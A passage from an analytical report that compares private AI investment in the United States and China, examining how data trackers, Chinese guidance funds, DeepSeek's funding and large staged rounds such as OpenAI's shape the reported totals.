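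Chinese counts are higher. Lee, in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, puts funding for Chinese AI startups in the first three months of 2026 at over 110 billion yuan (about $16.2 billion). Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, gives a figure for "embodied intelligence" alone, or AI that controls robots. Neither says who compiled the figures, but both are in yuan, which suggests a Chinese database.

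| Count | Period | $bn | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, all AI | 2025 | 10.5 | 1,013 |
| Chinese robotics count, from Wang | January to September 2025 | about 7 | 610 |
| PitchBook, all AI | 1 January to 12 April 2026 | 9.1 | 286 |
| Chinese AI count, from Lee | January to March 2026 | over 16.2 | not given |

The $7 billion robotics figure does not fit within PitchBook's $10.5 billion total. Software companies raised $4.2 billion of that total and chip companies $1.6 billion, which leaves $4.7 billion for everything else. Unless PitchBook counts many robot makers as software companies, it has either missed some of the robotics funding or does not label the companies that raised it as AI.

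PitchBook's total for early 2026 was 56 per cent of the Chinese count's, even though PitchBook's covered 12 more days. As a rough estimate, if Quid also captured 56 per cent of Chinese investment in 2025, the true Chinese total was about $22 billion, and the American lead was 13 to 1 instead of 23 to 1. The lead would fall below 10 to 1 only if Quid's coverage was below 43 per cent.

The 56 per cent is probably too low, because PitchBook took its figure less than two weeks after the quarter ended, and Hathaway found that PitchBook's deal counts keep rising for a year. The Chinese count may also apply the AI label more loosely.

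PitchBook's 2025 total for China also appears to include a false entry. Tng and George list a $700 million round for DeepSeek, the AI company in Hangzhou, dated 14 August 2025. But DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). The entry makes up 7 per cent of PitchBook's total. The databases also disagree about StepFun. CB Insights records a $719 million raise on 26 January 2026, while PitchBook records $567 million on 6 January.

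Chinese databases also have gaps. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) used two commercial databases of Chinese investment, Zero2IPO and CVSource, in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. They warn that the data come largely from public disclosures and companies' own reports, and may favour prominent, late-stage and successful deals. They therefore checked the data against Tianyancha, a company registration database that lists the shareholders of every firm in China.

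The three sources combined contain 331,302 private investments in Chinese firms from 2000 to 2023, of which about 22 per cent, or 73,000, went to AI firms. Each investment is one investor's stake in one company, so a round with five investors counts five times. Even at five investors a round, 73,000 investments would be nearly 15,000 rounds, while PitchBook lists 8,221 Chinese AI deals for 2016 to 2023. The combined data cover a longer period and use a much broader AI label, which explains part of the difference, so this comparison can't give a coverage rate either.

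A better test would repeat the method of Kaplan and colleagues, who checked databases against signed contracts. The Chinese law firm Han Kun has material for such a test. Its review of 2025 (汉坤, 2026) draws on about 250 venture capital and private equity deals that the firm helped to close that year. The review covers contract terms, such as investors' right to sell their shares back to the company, but not whether any database recorded the deals.

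Those buyback rights also affect the totals. Wang reports that more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private equity deals let investors demand their money back with interest if the company misses a target, such as a deadline for listing on a stock exchange. The founder is personally liable in about two thirds of cases. Some recorded Chinese investment is therefore closer to a loan. Investors have begun to enforce these clauses, and a sum of funding rounds does not subtract what companies pay back.

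### The departure of dollar funds

Foreign investors used to put a lot of money into Chinese startups, mostly through funds that raised dollars. According to Wang, deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture capital in 2018 to about 20 per cent in 2023. Dollar funds' share of new venture money raised for China fell from nearly 14 per cent in 2021 to barely 1 per cent by early 2025. Wang attributes the decline to rising tension between the American and Chinese governments, and says an American order of August 2023 restricting investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing sped it up.

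This could make Chinese startups harder to see from abroad. A fund that raises money from American universities and pension funds has reason to publicise its deals in English. It may also hope to list its companies in New York, where they would have to describe their earlier funding in public filings. Neither applies to a yuan fund backed by a Chinese city, so its deals may appear only in the local press or the company register.

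The evidence that this has happened is weak. PitchBook's count of Chinese AI deals fell by 35 per cent between 2021 and 2024, as we would expect if the database were missing more deals. But Wang reports that venture fundraising in China fell in 2024 to its lowest level in almost a decade, which suggests that much of the drop in deals was real. Chinese and Western counts also differed widely before the dollar funds left. For 2017, Tsinghua University counted nearly four times as much Chinese AI funding as CB Insights.

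Tng and George's data suggest that the effect is small. Deals with a foreign investor made up 9 to 10 per cent of the value of Chinese AI deals at their peak, between 2018 and 2021, and 7.1 per cent in 2025. By number, they have made up less than 3 per cent of deals in recent years, so nearly all the Chinese AI deals that PitchBook finds have no foreign investor. Wang's shares are much higher, but they cover all venture capital, not just AI, and Wang may have counted the Chinese arms of foreign firms as foreign.

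### How guidance funds work

Guidance funds are the largest source of Chinese money that Stanford HAI names as missing from its private totals. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) describes how they usually work. A central, provincial or local agency creates a fund, sets a target size and contributes part of the money from its budget. It tries to raise the rest, typically 70 to 80 per cent, from other investors. Officials call this "social capital", but much of it comes from state-owned companies and state banks. The first phase of the national chip fund had no private investors.

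Suppose a district government in Hangzhou announces a guidance fund of 1 billion yuan. The district pays in 250 million, a state bank and a state-owned company add 350 million, and the remaining 400 million never arrives. The fund puts 100 million into a smaller fund run by a private venture capital firm, and other investors add 300 million to that. The smaller fund then pays 40 million yuan for shares in Qinghe Routing, the fictional lorry software company.

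Of the 1 billion yuan announced, 600 million is raised and 40 million goes to Qinghe. Only 10 million of Qinghe's money, a quarter, came through the guidance fund. If a Western database includes the round, it will list a private venture capital firm as the investor and count all 40 million as private investment.

Real guidance funds have had similar gaps between their targets and what they raised.

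| Date | Funds | Target | Raised or committed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 1,741 | $1.55tn | $672bn | Luong and colleagues |
| End of 2024 | 2,023 | $1.44tn | $895bn | Wang |

Both rows use data from Zero2IPO. The second leaves out funds for public infrastructure partnerships, and including them would raise the committed sum to about $1.07 trillion. Wang notes that the figures for 2024 count money that investors have committed, whether or not they have paid it in. Some sources also cite fundraising targets without the sums raised. In an academic article on the funds, Wei, Ang and Jia give a target of $1.52 trillion for more than 1,800 funds in 2021.

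Money that a fund raises may not reach a company. Luong and colleagues cite a 2018 spot check by China's National Audit Office, which found that one in six provincial venture capital guidance funds had never made an outside investment. Some funds could not find suitable companies. Others used the money for loans or financial products, including nearly 2 billion yuan in Shandong province. Luong and colleagues relied on documents from 2014 to 2020, and the government has since tightened its rules, so the problem may now be smaller.

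Stanford HAI's timeline for March 2025 includes a $138 billion Chinese state fund for AI and other advanced technologies. This is almost certainly the national venture capital guidance fund that Wang describes, which has 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) of its own. The $138 billion is what the government hopes regional and private investors will contribute over the fund's lifetime. A separate national AI fund from January 2025 has 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion).

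### How researchers reached $912 billion and $184 billion

Stanford HAI takes its $184 billion estimate from Beraja and colleagues, who started with 1,863 government funds from Zero2IPO and CVSource. Most of these funds don't buy shares in companies directly, and 73 per cent of their money goes through other funds first. The researchers used Tianyancha's shareholder records to trace the money through up to four layers of funds, until they could link more than 90 per cent of it to companies that make goods or provide services. They ended up with 45,419 companies.

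To identify AI firms, they then searched the business descriptions of 80 million registered firms for keywords that included "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million firms matched. Government funds had invested in 9,623 of them, in more than 20,000 transactions worth $184 billion between 2000 and 2023, an average of $19 million per firm. A conveyor belt maker could count as an AI firm under this method by describing its business as automation. Quid's keywords are much narrower.

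The $912 billion covers every industry, from chips to scientific research services. Beraja and colleagues describe it in one place as money the funds had invested and in another as the funds' total capital. It is probably total capital, because CSET cites a 2023 Zero2IPO report that guidance funds had raised $940 billion, which is almost the same amount.

Beraja and colleagues report that AI firms received 23 per cent of the money the government funds invested, but the $184 billion that went to AI firms is only 20 per cent of the funds' $912 billion. It is 23 per cent of $800 billion, so the percentage may refer only to the money they traced to companies. In that case, nearly nine tenths of the funds' capital had reached companies, which is hard to reconcile with the idle money that Luong and colleagues describe. The tracing may have credited guidance funds with other investors' money, which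 in the Hangzhou example would mean counting 40 million yuan instead of 10 million.

Summaries of the research have made the numbers look bigger. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China, lists $912 billion as going to "strategic industries like AI". About a fifth of that went to AI, but a hurried reader could take the whole sum for AI spending. The brief also reports that 23 per cent of the money went to 1.4 million AI firms. The 1.4 million figure counts all registered firms that matched a keyword, and fewer than 1 in 100 of them received any government investment.

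### Adding guidance funds to the total

CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, an article for investors, uses the $184 billion to argue that total AI investment in the two countries is "considerably closer" than private funding suggests. We can test this claim by adding the full $184 billion to China's private total, which favours China as much as the estimate allows.

| What the Chinese total includes | United States, $bn | China, $bn | US ÷ China |
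|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2013–25 | 757.3 | 131.8 | 5.7 |
| The same plus $184bn | 757.3 | 315.8 | 2.4 |
| Private investment, 2013–23 | 361.8 | 110.0 | 3.3 |
| The same plus $184bn | 361.8 | 294.0 | 1.2 |
| Private investment, 2013–25, plus $912bn by mistake | 757.3 | 1,043.8 | 0.7 |

In the first comparison, the guidance fund estimate stops in mid-2023, but the private totals include 2025, which accounts for $285.9 billion, or 38 per cent, of the American total since 2013. If both series end in 2023, the American lead shrinks to 1.2 to 1, so CIW's conclusion is reasonable for the period the estimate covers.

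It is much less reasonable to think that guidance funds closed the gap in 2025. To match American private investment that year, they would have had to put $273 billion into Chinese AI companies, about 1.5 times the estimated $184 billion they invested from 2000 to 2023. Beraja and colleagues show the funds' AI investment growing steadily since 2015. If nearly all of the $184 billion came after that, the average was about $20 billion a year. If the funds invested twice that in 2025, and none of it was already in the private total, American private investment would still be more than five times the combined Chinese figure.

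The sum also counts some money twice. Of the 9,623 AI firms, 4,115 also had private investors, and those firms received 52 per cent of the government funds' investment. If the same share applies to the $184 billion, about $96 billion went to firms with private investors. Some of that money went into rounds that Western databases already count in full. PitchBook, for example, lists more than 140 Chinese AI deals with government-linked investors in 2025. Subtracting all $96 billion would put the American lead at 1.8 to 1 for 2013 to 2023, but the true overlap could be larger or smaller.

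State money also reaches the private totals through funds that look private. Wang reports that state-owned investors supplied 82 per cent of new money for Chinese venture funds in 2024. PitchBook classed only about 14 per cent of its Chinese AI deals in 2025 as government-linked, probably because it classifies an investor by who runs the fund, not by whose money is in it.

As the last row of the table shows, mistakenly treating the whole $912 billion as AI investment would put China ahead. With the correct figure, the United States leads even on the assumptions most favourable to China.

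The United States has no equivalent on this scale. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counts 30 announced government investments across all industries since the start of 2025, worth $26.7 billion in total. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports that many such deals are in critical minerals, chips and quantum computing. Lee cites a Brookings count of $7.2 billion in federal AI contracts up to March 2026, but those contracts buy services, not shares.

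### DeepSeek

DeepSeek shows that a leading developer can be almost absent from private investment data. Until 2026 it relied on money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund business of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. High-Flyer's spending on DeepSeek was not a funding round, so even an accurate count of private investment in 2025 would include nothing for the company, although its chatbot reached the top of Apple's American app chart that year.

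In June 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, at a valuation of more than $50 billion. Li calls the company China's most valuable AI startup. TechNews' *DeepSeek 完成首輪融資，估值在中國 AI 新創企業中最高* (2026) cites a lower Wall Street Journal figure for the amount raised, more than $6.7 billion.

Much of the money in DeepSeek's funding round came from its founder, Liang. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, names Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the top outside backers and reports that Liang put in a controlling share. Shortly before the deal closed, Tech Times' *DeepSeek Targets $59 Billion in First-Ever Raise* (2026) gave his contribution as 20 billion yuan. If that was the final amount, outside investors paid about 30 billion yuan, or $4.4 billion. A database that uses the headline figure will probably record the full $7.4 billion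 as private investment.

That sum is 60 per cent of Stanford HAI's total for all Chinese AI companies in 2025, so the total for 2026 will jump partly because DeepSeek changed its source of funding. It may jump again, since *China's DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the company was discussing another round within weeks, at a valuation of $70 billion.

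American companies such as Google and Meta also pay for their models from their own income, without outside investors. They are much bigger than High-Flyer, and the best available measure of their spending is capital expenditure.

### Capital expenditure in both countries

Lee gives estimates from Capital Group, an American investment manager, for the largest technology companies in each country.

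| Capital expenditure | United States, $bn | China, $bn | US ÷ China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 425 | 57 | 7.5 |
| 2026, forecast | 791 | 118 | 6.7 |

The American figure for 2025 agrees with the Congressional Research Service's estimate that major technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure. Late in 2025, Goldman Sachs forecast that China's leading internet companies would invest more than $70 billion in AI in 2026. That would be 15 to 20 per cent of what their American counterparts would spend, a ratio of between 5 and 7 to 1. Capital expenditure also pays for warehouses and offices, so none of these figures measures only AI spending.

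Quarterly figures are easier to misuse. According to Lee, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 64.7 billion yuan (about $9.5 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, while Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent $164.9 billion in the second. The ratio is 17 to 1, but the figures cover different quarters. Alibaba alone spent 67.7 billion yuan in the second quarter, more than all three Chinese companies had spent in the first, so the ratio for matching quarters must be lower.

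Including capital expenditure makes the American lead smaller as a ratio but larger in dollars. In 2025 the gap was $273 billion in private investment and $368 billion in capital expenditure. Together, the two kinds of spending come to $711 billion for the United States and $69 billion for China, or about 10 to 1. These totals are rough because they include some dollars twice. For example, a cloud company may buy shares in a startup, which uses the money to rent the cloud company's computers.

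Chinese state spending could change these figures. Lee reports that Chinese authorities were considering a plan to put about 2 trillion yuan into AI data centres over five years. That would be about $59 billion a year, roughly as much as China's big technology companies spent in 2025. The plan was still unfinished, so it should be counted among the announced sums. Because of American limits on chip exports, Chinese companies also can't always buy as much computing power as American companies for the same money.

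### Stock market listings and relocations

Private investment figures stop covering a company when it lists on a stock exchange. Four Chinese AI companies listed in Hong Kong within eight days in January 2026: the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax, and the chip designers Biren and Iluvatar CoreX. Tng and George put the total raised at $2.4 billion, equal to a fifth of China's private AI investment in 2025.

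Share sales by already listed companies can be even larger. Lee reports that Alibaba raised about $10.2 billion in 2026 to pay for AI development. That is more than four fifths of China's total private AI investment in 2025.

Some American AI companies have gone public too, such as CoreWeave, which rents out data centres and raised $1.5 billion when it listed in March 2025. But the largest American model developers were still private in 2025 and raised far more than Zhipu or MiniMax, including $40 billion for OpenAI in a single round. The private investment figures therefore include the main American developers but leave out two of their Chinese rivals. Adding $2.4 billion to China's total for 2025 would cut the American lead only from 23:1 to 19:1.

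PitchBook's listing figures can overstate how much companies raised. Tng and George give $9.5 billion for Hong Kong in 2025, but this is "exit value", which reflects what the companies were worth when they listed, not what they raised. When WeRide, a self-driving company in Guangzhou, listed on Nasdaq in 2024, it raised $120 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion.

WeRide also shows that databases can get a company's location wrong. PitchBook lists it as Chinese, while the AI Index listed a $400 million round from 2022 under the United States and the company's old name. Rounds also change country when a company actually moves its headquarters. American startups have little reason to move to China, so such moves mostly raise the American lead.

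Relocations to Singapore could account for little of the American lead in the AI Index's country figures. Companies in Singapore raised $1.8 billion in 2025, and counting all of it as Chinese would reduce the lead to 20 to 1. Companies that moved from China to the United States are harder to spot in a total of $285.9 billion, and counting their funding as Chinese would lower the American total as well as raise the Chinese one. Even so, the lead would fall to 10 to 1 only if the databases had attributed $14.7 billion of Chinese investment to the United States, which is more than they recorded for all of China.

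## The 2025 totals and the largest funding rounds

The American figure in the 23 to 1 ratio needs as much checking as the Chinese one, because it accounts for most of the recent change. According to Stanford HAI, private AI investment in 2025 rose 160 per cent in the United States, to $285.9 billion, and 32 per cent in China, to $12.4 billion. Those growth rates imply a ratio of about 12 to 1 for 2024, so the American lead roughly doubled in a year.

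### How few rounds make up the total

Companies in California raised $218 billion of the American total, or 76 per cent. Colorado was second with $19 billion and New York third with $13 billion. More than half of the states received less than $100 million each.

Quid recorded 28 rounds above $1 billion worldwide in 2025, compared with 15 the year before. The number of rounds below $50 million rose by 51 per cent. Stanford HAI does not publish how much the 28 largest rounds raised, but we can estimate it. Crunchbase found that rounds of $100 million or more brought in 77 per cent of AI funding in 2025, according to TechBriefly. If the same is true of Quid's data, its 344 rounds of that size raised about $265 billion. If the 286 rounds between $100 million and $500 million averaged $200 million, and the 30 between $500 million and $1 billion averaged $700 million, together they raised $78 billion.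 That leaves about $187 billion for the 28 largest, or 54 per cent of the world total. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts the share at almost half.

Three AI model developers received much of that money. CB Insights' newsletter *AI of the tiger* (2026) puts their 2025 funding at $41 billion for OpenAI, $32.5 billion for Anthropic and $12.8 billion for xAI. The table subtracts these sums from the AI Index total and leaves the Chinese total unchanged.

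| Taken out of the American total | United States, $bn | US ÷ China |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 285.9 | 23 |
| OpenAI's $40bn round | 245.9 | 20 |
| All 2025 funding of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 199.6 | 16 |
| All 28 rounds above $1bn (estimated) | about 99 | 8 |

The last row understates the American lead because it treats all 28 rounds as American. At least one went to a French model developer, Mistral, which raised $2 billion, according to a news report carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE. Removing the largest rounds widened the American lead in 2022, because Chinese car makers had raised so much, but in 2025 it cuts the lead by up to two thirds.

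Counting companies gives a similar answer and requires no estimates. Stanford HAI lists 1,953 newly funded AI companies in the United States and 161 in China, a ratio of about 12 to 1.

The typical American AI deal grew far less than the total. In PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), the median AI deal rose from $4.1 million in 2024 to $5.9 million in 2025, while the average rose from $30.1 million to $56.9 million. The *Venture Monitor* also reports that 0.05 per cent of deals received half of all American venture money in 2025, across all industries, which can't be right. With about 16,700 deals, that would mean eight deals shared $170 billion. But only five companies raised more than $5 billion that year, and they raised $84 billion in total, according to Crunchbase figures in TechRound. The intended figure was probably 0.5 per cent, or about 84 deals.

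### Generative AI: 110 to 1

Stanford HAI also publishes a subtotal for generative AI, meaning companies whose systems produce text, images or other content. American companies in this category raised $163.6 billion in 2025 and Chinese ones $1.5 billion, a ratio of about 110 to 1. Subtracting these from the full totals leaves $122.2 billion for the rest of American AI and $10.9 billion for the rest of Chinese AI, or 11 to 1, so the familiar 23 to 1 figure combines two very different ratios.

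The American subtotal depends heavily on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Without the CB Insights sums for these three companies, it drops to $77.3 billion and the ratio drops to 52 to 1.

The Chinese subtotal is so small that a single round can change the ratio a lot. StepFun's $719 million round, which CB Insights dates to 26 January 2026, would have lowered the ratio to 74 to 1 if it had closed four weeks earlier. Zhipu and MiniMax also raised money that month, but by selling shares to the public, so it counts neither toward 2025 nor as private investment. DeepSeek first raised money from outside investors in June 2026, and the roughly $4.4 billion they put in is three times the Chinese subtotal for 2025.

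PitchBook counted $4.2 billion raised by all Chinese AI software companies in 2025, which gives a rough ceiling for the Chinese figure. That total may include the false $700 million entry for DeepSeek. Even if all of those companies made generative AI, the American lead would be 39 to 1. Quid may well have missed some Chinese rounds, but no plausible number of missed rounds would bring the 2025 ratio near the 11 to 1 in the rest of the industry.

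The definition of generative AI is much less settled than the definition of AI. The OECD counts only $35.3 billion of generative AI investment worldwide in 2025, about a fifth of Quid's $170.9 billion and less than OpenAI's one round. It classes Anthropic, Mistral and xAI under "IT infrastructure and hosting", which raised $109.3 billion, so its generative category evidently leaves out much of what Quid includes. The ratio of 110 to 1 therefore applies to Quid's category in one calendar year and is a poor measure of how far ahead American model developers are.

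### The same year in five trackers

| Tracker | World, $bn | United States, $bn | China, $bn | United Kingdom, $bn | US ÷ China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | 344.7 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 23 |
| PitchBook | about 270 | 222.1 | 10.5 | – | 21 |
| OECD | 258.7 | 194 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 14 |
| CB Insights | 225.8 | about 192 | – | – | – |
| Crunchbase | 211 | 166 | – | – | – |

Two of these entries are calculated. PitchBook's world figure is 52.7 per cent of the $512 billion that GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments* reports for all industries. The American figure for CB Insights is based on the assumption that the 85 per cent share for January to September, given in Foley & Lardner's *What’s new in venture capital?* (2025), held for the full year.

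The trackers disagreed mainly about China for 2018, but for 2025 they disagree mainly about the United States. The highest US total for 2025 is 1.7 times the lowest, compared with 1.3 times for China.

One reason is that the AI Index counts money that is not venture capital. NVCA (2026), the American venture capital association, puts venture investment in California at $191.2 billion across all industries, which is $27 billion less than the AI Index reports for AI alone in the state. It ranks Texas fourth among the states with $12.8 billion, so Colorado must have received less than that, yet the AI Index reports $19 billion of AI investment there. Labeling too many companies as AI can't explain either gap, because the NVCA's figures include every industry. The two sources may assign some companies to different states, but the more likely cause is that Quid counts other private equity and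 probably some loans.

The trackers also report different amounts for xAI, probably because they treat loans differently. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q3 2025* (2025) lists a $10 billion round in the third quarter of 2025, while Crunchbase recorded $5.3 billion. PitchBook excludes debt-only financings but counts deals in which a company sells shares and borrows at the same time. Using the larger figure would have raised Crunchbase's American total by 3 per cent, so this rule explains only a small part of the $56 billion gap between Crunchbase and PitchBook.

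The OECD takes its data from Preqin, a British data company, and finds AI companies through Preqin's categories and a keyword search of company descriptions. Its American total appears to be missing at least one giant round. The five largest AI deals in its data add up to nearly $63 billion, but OpenAI's $40 billion round and Anthropic's rounds of $15 billion and $13 billion total $68 billion. The OECD must have left out one of these three rounds or recorded a smaller sum for it.

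The OECD's figure for China is $1.5 billion higher than Stanford HAI's. The OECD replaces some missing deal amounts on its website with a median, and the median AI deal in 2025 was $5 million. If it also did this for the country totals, 300 Chinese deals with undisclosed amounts would be enough to explain the difference.

The British figures differ by far more, at $13.8 billion from the OECD and $5.9 billion from Quid. Three deals worth $6.7 billion make up about half of the OECD's total, which would be $7.1 billion without them. Quid may have missed those deals, placed the companies in another country or classed the money as something other than private investment. The OECD doesn't name the deals, so it is hard to say which tracker is right. The deals also affect which country ranks second. Asia Business Daily's *72% of AI Venture Capital Goes to the U.S* (2025) reported that the United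 Kingdom was ahead of China in OECD data for January to September, but by the end of the year China was ahead by $0.1 billion.

CSET also publishes totals, but it adds takeovers to Crunchbase's rounds and estimates missing amounts, so its figures don't belong in the same table. Including takeovers could raise the 2025 total a great deal. Google agreed to buy the cybersecurity company Wiz for $32 billion, and if a tracker that counts takeovers labels Wiz as AI, that purchase alone would add more than twice what any tracker found for all Chinese AI companies.

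The lowest American total is still 12 times the highest Chinese one. The ratio falls to between 7 and 8 to 1 if China's true total was $22 billion, the rough estimate that allows for rounds missing from Western databases. The United States leads in every combination, but the claim of a tenfold lead holds only if the databases are reasonably complete for China.

### Whose money it was

The OECD also tries to sort the money by the investors' country. By this measure, American investors supplied $124 billion to AI companies in 2025, British investors $20.7 billion and Chinese investors $17.2 billion. The American total is about seven times the Chinese one. The OECD does not identify the investors' country for about $36 billion.

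The method is crude. The OECD rarely knows what each investor paid, so it divides every deal equally among the countries involved. In OpenAI's $40 billion round, SoftBank, a Japanese company, paid $30 billion of the money OpenAI eventually received. If all the other investors had been American, the OECD's rule would credit Japan with only half of the round and American investors with several billion dollars that SoftBank paid.

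### How OpenAI's $40 billion arrived

OpenAI's funding round announced on 31 March 2025 was widely reported as $40 billion, and Stanford HAI's timeline lists it that way. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), however, describes an investment of "up to" $40 billion in two payments, of which SoftBank could pass $10 billion to other investors. The first payment, in April, would be $10 billion. The second, in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI had by then reorganised how its for-profit arm shared out its profits, and $10 billion otherwise.

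Investors had firmly committed $20 billion, and the other $20 billion was conditional. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could look for other investors if SoftBank cut its share. SoftBank bought rights that would convert into shares of a new company once OpenAI had reorganised, rather than ordinary shares.

OpenAI met the condition. SoftBank had paid $7.5 billion in April and paid the remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Other investors put in $11 billion, which brought the total to $41 billion.

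| Date | Announced, $bn | Firmly committed, $bn | Paid, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| End of April 2025 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 26 December 2025 | 41 | 41 | 41 |

The 2025 totals are therefore about right, whichever column a tracker uses. But the contract allowed the second payment to slip into early 2026 in some circumstances, and a one-week delay would have moved about $31 billion into the 2026 total of any tracker that counts money when it arrives.

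Quarterly figures were less reliable. The legal blog Free Writings (2025) reported a CB Insights total of $116.1 billion for AI funding in the first half of 2025. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Sector Remains Steady with Consistent VC Inflows, Shifting Deal Dynamics* (2026) later gave the CB Insights total for the full year as $225.8 billion, including $83.2 billion in the fourth quarter. Its earlier article *AI Funding on Track to Double 2024's Record Total of $108B* (2025) put the third quarter above $45 billion. That leaves less than $98 billion for the first half, at least $18 billion below the earlier figure. The simplest explanation is that CB Insights first counted the whole OpenAI round in March and later moved the second payment to December. Its final figure of $41 billion for OpenAI also matches what investors paid rather than what they announced.

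PitchBook seems to have counted the whole sum in the first quarter. Its largest American deal of the fourth quarter was Anthropic's $15 billion, so that quarter's total can't include OpenAI's December money. As a result, CB Insights shows AI funding ending 2025 at a record, while PitchBook's fourth-quarter venture total, which covers all industries, is slightly below its first-quarter peak. Someone could therefore cite a reputable chart to argue either that the boom was speeding up by the end of 2025 or that it was slowing down.

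### The $122 billion round of 2026

OpenAI's next round was three times as large and came with more conditions. SoftBank's share was $30 billion, due in equal payments in April, July and October, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) reported that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, also planned to pay $30 billion in three instalments.

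Amazon's $50 billion was the largest part. OpenAI announced that $15 billion would come at first and $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". Reuters cited a report that the conditions could be a stock market listing or achieving artificial general intelligence, loosely defined as AI that matches human abilities across most tasks. Amazon blacked out the milestone in its filing with the American regulator, along with the events that would end its obligation to pay, GeekWire found. Outsiders therefore could not judge how likely the $35 billion was. Amazon eventually paid all of it without explaining why, although OpenAI had not gone public, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*.

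SoftBank made the first two payments of its follow-on investment in OpenAI on schedule. SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) records $10 billion on 1 April, and SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) records another $10 billion on 1 July. SoftBank borrowed the full amount both times. A funding database would correctly record these payments as purchases of shares, but SoftBank has to repay its lenders whether or not OpenAI succeeds.

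PitchBook counted all $122 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), although at least $20 billion of it, SoftBank's second and third payments, was not due until later in the year. VentureXpert, by contrast, usually recorded only the first instalment, according to the study of signed contracts by Kaplan and colleagues. Either method is acceptable, but a total that includes promised money is comparable with another country's total only if that total includes it too.

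### Investors who are also suppliers

Amazon is both an investor in OpenAI and one of its suppliers. OpenAI agreed to use 2 gigawatts of computing capacity built on Amazon's own chips, and the two companies' earlier agreements could be worth $100 billion over eight years, according to PYMNTS. At $12.5 billion a year, OpenAI would pay Amazon the equivalent of Amazon's $50 billion investment in four years. Microsoft, which also supplies cloud computing to OpenAI, invested in the 2025 round. PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest commercial partners.

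This makes the totals harder to interpret. For example, a cloud company might pay Qinghe Routing, the fictional lorry software firm, $100 million for shares, while Qinghe signs a contract to rent $100 million of computing from the same company. Every database would record a $100 million round. If the cloud company had instead given Qinghe the computing time in exchange for the shares, Qinghe would be in the same position, but a database might record nothing, or whatever value the parties put on the computing.

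There is a good case for counting such rounds in full. The startup gives up real shares and gets computing, which it would have bought anyway because it is the largest cost of developing a leading AI model. The case against is that the startup can't spend the money freely, and the supplier may be investing partly to create demand for its own product. The share price may then be a poor guide to what an investor with nothing to sell would pay.

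Some supplier finance never turns into cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract that Anthropic published before its planned stock market listing. Under the contract, Broadcom, a chip company, accepts up to $42 billion of notes (a form of debt) in place of the rent that an Anthropic subsidiary owes it for equipment. The agreement rules out any payment in cash. The notes normally carry 9 per cent annual interest, which is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent grows to about $1.09 billion after a year.

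The Broadcom notes are debt rather than private investment, because nobody is buying shares. A tracker that includes new debt could still count their $42 billion, which is more than three times the total Quid found for China in 2025. Google's and Amazon's agreements with Anthropic are closer to ordinary investment but are tied to milestones. Google can make $30 billion conditional on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's payments depend on how much computing capacity is delivered. Anthropic has blacked out the targets, and anyone compiling a database from press releases would have to guess how much of the money will be paid.

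Supplier-investors are common enough in the United States to affect the national total. PitchBook-NVCA found that deals with at least one corporate investor made up about two thirds of American AI deal value in 2025. That share overstates the suppliers' contribution, because it counts the whole of each deal and many corporate investors are not suppliers. Even without any of those deals, the American total would be about $74 billion, seven times PitchBook's total for China with every Chinese deal included. Excluding only American deals also favors China in the comparison, since Tencent, which sells cloud computing there, invested in both StepFun and DeepSeek.

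Trackers can also count the same pledge twice. Anthropic said its $30 billion round of February 2026 included part of the money Microsoft and Nvidia had already announced. The $15 billion round PitchBook recorded for Anthropic in the last quarter of 2025 was very probably that earlier announcement. A tracker that includes both rounds in full counts some of the money in both years. The overlap could be as much as $15 billion, which is more than China's total for 2025.

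### The totals for 2026

American startups in all industries raised $267.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, by PitchBook's count. That is more than they raised in any full year before 2025 except 2021. Five companies, all developers or heavy users of AI, raised 73 per cent of the total, and the rest of the market raised $72.2 billion.

The next table counts those five rounds strictly. It excludes the $75 billion of OpenAI's round planned for later instalments ($20 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia and $35 billion from Amazon), the Anthropic money that may already be in the 2025 total, and the non-equity part of xAI's round, which CB Insights puts at $12.5 billion.

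| Company | Counted by PitchBook, $bn | Strict reading, $bn |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 122 | 47 |
| Anthropic | 30 | 15 |
| xAI | 20 | 7.5 |
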